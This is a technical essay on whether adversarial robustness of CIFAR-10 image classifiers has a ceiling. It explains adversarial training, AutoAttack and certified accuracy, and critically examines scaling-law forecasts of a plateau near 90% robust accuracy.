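# Whether adversarial robustness has a ceiling: scaling forecasts and the case for and against perfect robustness

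## What adversarial robustness is and what a ceiling on it would mean

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and they make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can usually fool one by making very small changes to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label them correctly.

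Most measurements of adversarial robustness use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cat and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, has been close to 100% for years, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best figure of 99.50%. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every alteration the attacker is allowed to make, is far lower. The most robust network in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network trained ordinarily, without any defence, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

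A decade of work has raised robust accuracy from zero to about three quarters, on a dataset that most machine learning researchers consider a toy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) forecast that it will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into training. Whether it must level off at all depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, how researchers measure success, and what kind of obstacle limits robustness.

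### The attacker's budget

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In the usual one, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may change the image in any way as long as the size of the change stays within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image with a norm. A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, so a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one of them. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Researchers rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so they write the standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 as 8/255. It lets the attacker move every number up or down by as much as 8 levels,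 about 3% of the full range. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker shift a single number by half its range or all of them by about 2 levels each.

A change of 8/255 would brighten a mid-grey patch from level 128 to 136, which few people would notice without the original beside it. An attacker, though, chooses whether to raise or lower each number separately, and on a magnified thumbnail the result tends to look like faint coloured mottling, most visible in smooth areas such as sky. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls this budget unrealistically strong because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the altered images. That is a fair point about security in practice, but it doesn't settle whether a person would still call the altered image a horse, and the argument over ceilings depends largely on that.

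### Adversarial training and the standard attacks

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training: train the network on images perturbed to fool it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

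Here x is an image, y is its label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The network f has adjustable weights θ, and the loss L is larger the further the network's output is from the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most on this image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data distribution 𝒟.

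Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number a short step in the harmful direction (2/255 in the training runs of Bartoldson and colleagues).
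4. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255, then return to step 2.

Training typically uses ten rounds of this for every image, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Many recent networks are trained with a variant called TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). TRADES takes the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions.

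PGD is also used to test robustness, but the test can fail badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a published CIFAR-10 network whose outputs were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD had no direction to follow, so the network looked robust. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, restored the gradient and exposed the weakness.

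Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. AutoAttack runs them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to flip, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, all but two scored lower than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

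*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) bases its leaderboard on this test. It admits only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop during prediction, because defences that break these rules mostly hinder the standard attacks without making the classifier much harder to fool.

### Why attacks overestimate and proofs underestimate

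Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because its definition covers every image the attacker could produce. Even if the attacker could use only whole pixel levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in a thumbnail would have 17 possible settings, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidate images around that one thumbnail. That is far too many to test, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists) even for networks with a single layer.

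If an attack finds a harmful change, the image is not robust, but if it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. For example, the 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is the AutoAttack score of a network called MeanSparse. An attack adapted to the network's design has since lowered that figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks the network second, behind one from Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%.

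*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget makes the network mislabel the image. This is a lower estimate of robust accuracy, because a proof can fail when the verifier is weak even if the network is not. Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate, so where both numbers exist for the same network, its true robust accuracy lies between them. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, which fixes its robust accuracy to within half a point, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For the networks at the top of the leaderboard, only the upper estimate is available.

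### Four kinds of limit

Robust accuracy might rise with scale and then flatten for several reasons. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. A slightly different division is more useful for interpreting a performance curve, because this list doesn't account for errors in the test labels.

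A practical limit is a level of robustness beyond which further gains require more compute or data than anyone can supply. For example, if every thousandfold increase in compute halves a training recipe's errors, a laboratory whose model is 75% accurate under attack would need a thousand times its present compute to reach 87.5%, and a million times to reach about 94%. Reaching 99% would be possible in principle, but the laboratory would run out of money first. This limit is specific to the recipe, so a better recipe would raise it.

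A label limit arises when some perturbed images no longer fit their labels. Suppose that in 10% of test images, the cat is so indistinct that changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels can turn it into what everyone would call a dog. These perturbed images are usually called invalid images. The benchmark still counts only "cat" as correct, so a classifier that matched human judgement exactly would score 90%. The limit is not strict, because a classifier could exceed it by answering "cat" regardless of what the image now shows.

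An existence limit holds for every possible classifier on a given data distribution and budget. For example, if half of all pictures are dark squares at level 120 and half are light squares at level 130, a classifier can easily reach 100% clean accuracy. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can bring either square to 125. Whichever label the classifier gives 125, it fails on one whole class, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. If the light squares were at 140 instead, the cap would vanish, because dark squares could get no higher than 128 and light ones no lower than 132, and a dividing line at 130 would be perfectly robust. Zhang and colleagues give a striped version of this example, in which the classifier with no clean errors is wrong on every attacked input and the best achievable robust error is one half. The indistinct cats above fall under an existence limit only if the attacker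 can produce the same altered picture from a genuine photograph of a dog.

Under a learning limit, a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it with feasible data, model size or computation. A practical limit, by contrast, can be overcome with a feasible training recipe. Suppose each picture shows a bold black-and-white pattern that encodes the word "cat" or "dog" in a strong cipher, and that one corner pixel is also a shade lighter for cats. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the corner pixel. It gets every clean image right, but an attacker can fool it by adjusting that pixel. Anyone with the key to the cipher has a perfectly robust classifier, because changing a pixel by 8 levels cannot turn black into white, but no amount of training on examples will recover the key. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) shows formally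 that, in the strongest case, a robust classifier can exist while no efficiently learned classifier does better than chance against the attacker.

These cases can't be told apart from the curve alone. Suppose robust accuracy is 60%, 68%, 72% and 74% at successive tenfold increases in compute. The gains halve each time, so a formula fitted to the points will put the ceiling at 76%. Indistinct cats, overlapping grey squares or an undiscovered cipher key could all produce those numbers. So could a recipe whose gains are about to settle at one point per tenfold increase, which would eventually pass 76%, but only with far more compute. Researchers call the loss that a scaling law predicts would remain at infinite model size and data the irreducible loss, but it is irreducible only for a particular training recipe, data source and set of labels.

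Other evidence can distinguish the cases. If people shown the perturbed images disagree with the labels, that suggests a label limit. If images with different labels can be turned into the same picture by allowed perturbations, that establishes an existence limit. If a new algorithm scores well above the old plateau at the same budget, and maintains that score under stronger attacks, that shows the plateau was a practical limit.

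### What perfect robustness requires

Perfect robustness means a robust accuracy of exactly 100%. It also requires perfect clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error, which is the mistakes on clean images, and boundary error, which is the images that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can make it misclassify within the allowed budget. The top network on RobustBench has a robust error of 26.3 points, of which 6.3 are natural error and 20.0 are boundary error, so almost a quarter of its error occurs without any attack.

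The phrase has at least three meanings, and a proof or forecast about one may not carry over to another.

On a finite test set, perfect robustness means that no allowed change to any of the 10,000 test images produces a wrong label. Even a lookup table could achieve this by storing the test set and giving every nearby image the label of its stored neighbour. It would score 100% as long as no two differently labelled test images lie within 16/255 of each other (twice the budget), but it would be useless on new photographs.

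Perfect robustness on the whole data distribution means that a newly drawn image has no chance of being vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense, calling a model perfectly robust to a class of attacks when its average worst-case loss is at or near zero. Impossibility theorems generally concern this version. No test can confirm it outright, because a model that had no failures on 10,000 new images could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

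Measuring robustness against human judgement changes which answers count as correct. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, note that researchers compare a classifier's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original image, the label of the original, or the true label of the altered image. Benchmarks use the label of the original. Human judgement corresponds to the true label of the altered image, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes is usually impossible to measure because nobody has labelled the altered images. The two standards agree as long as no allowed change alters what the picture shows, and Croce and colleagues say that the standard budgets are meant to ensure this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial changes to exclude any that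 alter the true label.

When the condition fails, a classifier can do well by one standard and badly by the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, far larger than 8/255. Within that budget, they altered digits so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was sound, but it guaranteed the original label on images that people now read differently. The forecast plateau near 90% is likewise a score against the original labels. If the remaining 10% were all invalid images, a network could be perfectly robust by the human standard at 90% but not at 100%.

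## Scaling laws for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers

To estimate how well a training method would perform at larger scales, researchers train many small and medium-sized networks, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend the curve. The main input is usually compute, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications). Two studies have fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Both found that robustness improves slowly with compute, but only one forecasts a plateau. The forecasts differ largely because the studies used different formulas.

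### A power law with no plateau

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. All were WideResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 36 to 266 million adjustable weights, or parameters. The recipe varied too: the original adversarial training loss or TRADES, one to ten attack steps per image, 100 or 400 passes through the data, and with or without a million synthetic images. The runs spanned about two orders of magnitude of compute (a hundredfold). The researchers split that range into 19 bins, kept the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted a power law:

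$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}, \qquad C = 50.86,\quad \alpha = 0.01$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the best scores. C depends on the unit of compute, and the exponent α sets the rate of progress. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A network at 71%, the best published score at the time, would therefore rise to about 72.7%. To reach 90%, accuracy has to grow by a factor of 90/71, or 1.268, and the number n of tenfold increases this takes is

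$$n = \frac{\log_{10} 1.268}{0.01} \approx 10.3$$

Reaching 90% would take about twenty billion times the compute. But the published exponent, 0.01, is rounded to two decimal places, so the fitted value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015. Reaching 90% would take 20.6 orders of magnitude more compute at 0.005 and 6.9 at 0.015, so rounding alone can change the estimate by a factor of more than 10^13.

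The data would not support a much sharper estimate anyway. Over a hundredfold range of compute, an exponent of 0.01 amounts to a gain of less than three points. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published network with a reported score of 63.58%, but their copy reached only 59.92%, although they had checked the code and settings carefully. Their formula implies that closing that gap would take nearly 400 times the compute, so some unidentified implementation detail mattered more than the whole range of compute they studied. They list this discrepancy among their limitations, along with the lack of confidence intervals. Their best network reached 60.14%, so the calculation from 71% also applies their slope to a network outside their study.

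This formula cannot show whether accuracy has a ceiling, because a power of compute grows forever. It predicts 100% accuracy after 14.9 tenfold increases in compute and more than 100% after that. If the error rate instead follows a power law, starting at 29% and falling by the same 1.65 points with the first tenfold increase, accuracy approaches 100% without passing it. Reaching 90% then takes about 18 tenfold increases instead of 10. The two curves would be almost impossible to tell apart over a hundredfold range of compute.

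The study gives good reason to think that increasing compute alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness with the methods of 2023. It found that synthetic data, the choice of loss and model size were the most useful predictors of a network's score, and that networks trained with synthetic images scaled better than the others. The largest synthetic dataset it used had one million images.

### Adding data and data quality to the law

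Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 300 million synthetic images in the runs behind their scaling laws, and included the quality of those images in the formula. Their 238 training runs used more than 10^22 FLOPs in total. The networks were again WideResNets, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. They kept the training recipe almost fixed, using TRADES with ten attack steps and adjusting the learning rate and batch size to the size of the dataset.

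CIFAR-10 supplies only 50,000 training images, so the researchers generated more with diffusion models and a related type of generator, which turn random noise into pictures over a series of steps. Fewer steps give worse pictures. They graded the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. To compute it, researchers pass both sets through a fixed, pretrained network that turns each image into a list of features, then compare the means μ and covariances Σ of the features for the real (r) and generated (g) images:

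$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and an FID of zero indicates that the means and covariances match exactly. One generator, run with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 steps, gave datasets with FIDs of 35.54, 14.26, 6.79, 2.48 and 1.82 respectively. Two other generators reached 1.76 and 1.65. Training sets ranged from 5 million images to 100 million for four of the seven datasets, and to 30 million for the other three. One further run, used only for the third formula below, combined the three best datasets into 300 million images. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once, so the size of the dataset is the number of distinct images.

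After training, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded each network's TRADES loss. They fitted three kinds of formula to these losses.

The simplest approach, the envelope method, uses the runs on one dataset at a time. It finds the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute and fits a power law to those points. The power law has no constant term, so the predicted loss keeps falling towards zero as compute grows.

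The formula behind the 90% forecast comes from the Chinchilla study of language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it vanishes as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, and it vanishes as D grows. E' is the irreducible loss. Data quality enters through two of the coefficients:

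$$E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}$$

Here ε is a fitted exponent, not the perturbation budget. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the floor, which is 0.48 at an FID of zero, 0.56 at 1.76 and 0.67 at 6.79. Because ζ is negative, adding more images reduces the loss less when the images are poor.

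The researchers first fitted the five basic parameters to runs on the best dataset, then held them fixed and estimated ε and ζ from runs on three other datasets. They left out small networks trained on large, good datasets, which did worse than the formula predicted. This excluded 12 of the 40 runs on the best dataset, but including them raises E only from 0.48 to 0.49.

The Chinchilla-style formula fitted badly whenever they included the worst dataset, so they tried a third, which treats poor data as a bottleneck:

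$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

More data helps when there are few images, because B/D dominates the bracket, but it stops helping when there are many, because the term containing FID then dominates. This single formula describes all seven datasets and gives an irreducible loss of 0.52 at an FID of zero.

### From a loss of 0.48 to an accuracy of 90%

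A loss is not an accuracy. To convert one into the other, Bartoldson and colleagues took the networks trained on their best dataset at the points where their loss was lowest, and fitted a straight line with an R² of 0.98:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times \text{loss}$$

The Chinchilla-style formula's loss of 0.48 corresponds to the forecast plateau of 89.8% robust accuracy, and the bottleneck formula's 0.52 corresponds to 86.8%. Both figures assume unlimited images with an FID of zero, which no generator in the study came close to producing at scale. With data at an FID of 1.76, the Chinchilla-style formula levels off at about 83%. The bottleneck formula levels off at about 79%, because its quality term adds about 0.07 to the loss even with infinite images.

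Robustness approaches the plateau very slowly. If compute is split optimally between N and D, the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to FLOPs^(−αβ/(α+β)), an exponent of about −0.117. Ten times the compute removes about 24% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 370 times the compute. Even with perfect data, 10^25 FLOPs would give about 86% robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, which they equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is about 700 million times the roughly 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs used for their most robust network. For that much compute, the formula gives a network of about 3 trillion parameters and a training set of about 45 trillion distinct images.

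The 10^30 FLOPs estimate is imprecise because the curve is nearly flat near the target. By the published parameters, 10^28 FLOPs gives 88.0% accuracy, 10^30 gives 88.7% and 10^32 gives 89.2%. The paper's estimate of average human accuracy is 90.46%, slightly above the curve's limit of 89.8%, so the formula never reaches it. It is safer to treat 10^30 as the scale at which the curve nearly levels off. The imprecision hardly matters in practice, since even 10^28 FLOPs is out of reach.

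### What the researchers' checks can confirm

Bartoldson and colleagues support their scaling laws with agreement between the three methods, accurate predictions for datasets held out of the fit, and new networks trained to the laws' specifications.

The three methods do agree on how to divide compute between model and data. All of them implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. The researchers then trained a network of 79 million parameters on more data within the same budget, and it scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the old record. The prediction succeeded, and scaling laws are most useful for predictions of this kind.

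The three methods agree much less on the long-run level of robustness. For data at an FID of 1.76 and 10^25 FLOPs of compute, the envelope method predicts a loss of 0.50, the Chinchilla-style formula 0.61 and the bottleneck formula 0.63. On the accuracy line, these losses correspond to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The envelope method's 0.50 is also below 0.56, the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla-style formula for the same data. The envelope method therefore predicts that 10^25 FLOPs is enough to reach a loss that the Chinchilla-style formula rules out at any amount of compute.

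The two formulas that have a plateau put it three points apart at an FID of zero, which is fairly close, but both assume a constant term from the start. Their agreement is also less convincing because of how the bottleneck formula was fitted. A fitting program adjusts guessed starting values until the fit stops improving. The guesses were 5, 6 and 7 for A, 6,500, 7,000 and 7,500 for B, and 0.5 and 0.6 for E. The final values were A = 6.0, B = 7000.0 and E = 0.52, so A and B seem hardly to have moved. The fit may still be good, since the remaining parameters can compensate, but an E of 0.52 from a search that began at 0.5 and 0.6 is not strong independent confirmation of 0.48.

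The Chinchilla study had a related problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the study's data from a published figure and refitted the same formula. Their estimate of the irreducible loss was 1.82, up from 1.69, partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the study probably had fewer than 500. A proportional change in the CIFAR-10 floor would move the plateau by two to three percentage points. That wouldn't change the overall conclusion, but a single fitted value of E can't distinguish between, say, 87% and 92%.

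In the held-out test, the researchers accurately predicted losses on the datasets with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. However, 1.76 lies between the FIDs of 1.65 and 1.82 that they had used for fitting, and 14.26 is worse than any FID in the fit. Estimating the plateau requires extrapolating in the opposite direction, to an FID of zero. The test also didn't involve larger networks or more images than the fit had covered. It is good evidence that the formula models the effect of data quality reasonably well over the range studied, but it provides little evidence about infinite scale.

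The record network, a WideResNet with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million examples, went beyond that range. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. For that size and amount of data, the Chinchilla-style formula predicts a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%, which is very close. But the network used only about six times as much compute as the largest run in the fitted grid, and at that budget a formula without a constant does equally well, with a prediction that differs by about one point. The accuracy line is also based on a PGD attack, which gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack does, and the network's training data included some real CIFAR-10 images. The result therefore can't be used to choose between the formulas.

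### How the constant term creates the plateau

The Chinchilla-style curve for data at an FID of 1.76 can be compared with two other curves that give the same losses at the smallest and largest budgets in the fitted grid, 2 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^20 FLOPs. One of these curves has a smaller constant term than the Chinchilla-style curve, and the other has none.

| Constant term | Loss at 2 × 10^17 FLOPs | Loss at 8 × 10^18 | Loss at 2 × 10^20 | Loss at 10^25 | Accuracy at unlimited scale |
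|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (fitted) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 83% |
| 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 | no plateau |

The curves never differ by more than about 2% across the thousandfold range that the runs covered, but their predictions differ considerably outside it. The curve with no constant gives a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, the same as the envelope method's published prediction. If it continued at that rate, then at around 3 × 10^29 FLOPs it would cross the loss that the accuracy line equates with 100% accuracy. That is slightly less compute than the amount proposed for merely human performance.

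The choice was a little less arbitrary than the comparison suggests, because the actual fit used networks that varied in size and data separately, which constrains the constant better than a single curve does. The runs may favour a positive constant quite strongly, but the published results give each irreducible loss without an error bar, so a reader can't tell how strongly.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) makes a good case for including a constant. On six language models from the Pythia series, leaving it out changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) included a constant in a joint formula for model size and data, but its fitted value was zero. A formula with a constant therefore doesn't always produce a floor, so the floor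 in the CIFAR-10 fit counts as evidence, but only about the shape of the curve where there are data.

Extrapolating the fitted curve is risky. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that a change in the curve's constant can offset a change in its steepness, so the fitted irreducible error does not measure the true one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws appear even in small language models, but that extrapolating the loss from them compounds small errors. The CIFAR-10 forecast needs a long extrapolation because the curve was still falling at the largest budget in the grid, where, by the fitted formula, more than a fifth of the loss was still reducible.

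Lourie and colleagues also found that small networks are much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate, and they got an accurate law only after trying 256 combinations of settings at each scale. This could matter here because Bartoldson and colleagues chose their settings by dataset size. Nobody has shown that their small networks were less well tuned than their large ones, but if they were, the early part of the curve would be too high and too steep. The later part would then seem to flatten more than it should, and the fitted floor would be too high.

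*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measures the uncertainty in forecasts made with the standard Chinchilla fitting procedure, which the CIFAR-10 study largely follows. The procedure runs a search from many starting points and reports the single best result. The paper took four published sets of language-model runs and looked for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as the reported ones. When the alternative curves were extended to 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. The CIFAR-10 estimate of 10^30 FLOPs is about four billion times the compute of the largest run in the fitted grid.

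All of these formulas also assume that a single smooth trend continues. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formula whose slope can change at one or more points, and reported that it extrapolates considerably better than the alternatives on a large set of tasks. Some of the tasks had sharp turns after a long stretch of little change. If robustness had such a turn, runs from before it would give no sign of it. There is no particular evidence of one on CIFAR-10, but a curve fitted to three orders of magnitude can't rule one out in the next nine.

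### From a plateau to "impossible"

Bartoldson and colleagues write in their abstract that "perfect robustness is impossible" and present this as a prediction of their scaling laws. Even if the constant term is real and its value is right, the conclusion requires two more steps.

A minimum loss above zero does not imply that accuracy must stay below 100%. The TRADES loss in these runs is the loss on clean images plus five times a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack, and neither term has to be zero for every answer to be right. For example, a network might give the correct class a probability of 70% on every clean image and 60% on every attacked one, with the rest spread over the other classes in the same proportions both times. Its clean and robust accuracy would both be 100%. Its clean loss would be −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and the change in its output (the Kullback–Leibler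 divergence between the two sets of probabilities) would be 0.022. Multiplied by five, that change adds 0.11, so the total loss would be about 0.46, close to the supposedly irreducible 0.48.

The training recipe encourages some caution of this kind through label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. A network that learned this perfectly would make no errors but still have a loss of about 0.1 against the true labels.

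The forecast of 90% accuracy depends on a straight-line relation between loss and accuracy, since a minimum loss doesn't by itself imply a maximum accuracy. By the fitted formula, the networks used to fit the line had losses between roughly 0.9 and 0.7. The predicted plateau is at a loss of 0.48, which extends the line beyond those networks by about the width of the fitted range. The relation can't remain straight all the way to zero loss, because the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and would give 126% at zero. Where it bends, and in which direction, is unknown. Accuracy could also level off below 90%, because a network can reduce its loss by becoming more confident about images it already classifies correctly.

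The other step is generalizing from these networks to all networks. Every run used a WideResNet, the same loss with the same weighting, and much the same training procedure. A different architecture or training method would have its own curve, and the study gives no way to calculate that curve's constant from the one for WideResNets. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures, and suggest testing their findings on vision transformers (a newer type of image network) and other datasets. In one figure caption, they make a narrower claim than in the abstract, saying that state-of-the-art techniques cannot solve the problem "even with infinite compute".

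They also recognised that the fitted curve did not show why robustness levelled off, and asked whether the irreducible error reflected a flaw in their scaling laws or a fundamental obstacle to robustness. They then turned to a small test on people, who also seemed to level off near 90%. The match with the forecast ceiling is suggestive, though it is closer for the Chinchilla-style formula's 89.8% than for the bottleneck formula's 86.8%. If the match holds up, the ceiling comes from the limits of the labels.

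## How the forecast compares with results since 2024

Researchers have raised the CIFAR-10 record only slightly since the forecast appeared. Bartoldson and colleagues held it in 2024 with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the best later result that still stands is 74.97%, about 15 points below the forecast plateau. Results this far below the plateau can show whether other kinds of network follow the same curve, but they are weak evidence about where the curve levels off.

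### The record from 2017 to 2026

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores about 44% under AutoAttack. Much of the progress after that came from synthetic training images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists results for one architecture, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters. It reached 64.20% with a million synthetic images and 66.11% with 100 million, both in 2021, then 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million images from a better generator. The length of training also changed. Peng and colleagues redesigned the network in 2023 and gained only 0.4 points more.

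| Year | Network | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | about 44% | adversarial training with PGD |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.11% | 100 million synthetic images |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | better synthetic images |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | redesigned WideResNet |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | more and better images, larger network, longer training |
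| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28%, later cut to 73.10% | altered features, no retraining |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | 74.97% | new architecture, longer training |

Little evidence of a higher result had appeared by December 2026. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust networks on RobustBench for this setting, none from after 2024. The leaderboard omits the vision transformer, which would rank first if it were included.

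Much of the newer work has other aims. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) is about reducing the compute needed for adversarial training, and its best small network scores 50.45%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an add-on for mid-sized networks and reports 50.59%.

The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues gives about 76% for ten times the compute of their record run, so even a WideResNet should still have room to improve. Nobody has published a run of that size, so this pause doesn't mean that the curve has flattened.

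### A vision transformer above the curve

All the networks behind the forecast were WideResNets, which build up a picture of the image by combining neighbouring pixels, layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares every patch with every other from the first layer on. Researchers had thought transformers unsuitable for robust training on small datasets because they overfit. Wu and colleagues got around this with the same 50 million synthetic images that had produced the 70.69% WideResNet, and otherwise kept close to its training recipe. They tried two sizes, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, and two ways of scaling up:

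| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' WideResNet | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger model) | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 (longer training) | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (both) | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

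An epoch here is 50,000 images, so the last run used 500 million examples. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues used the same number, but the last run reused each synthetic image about eight times.

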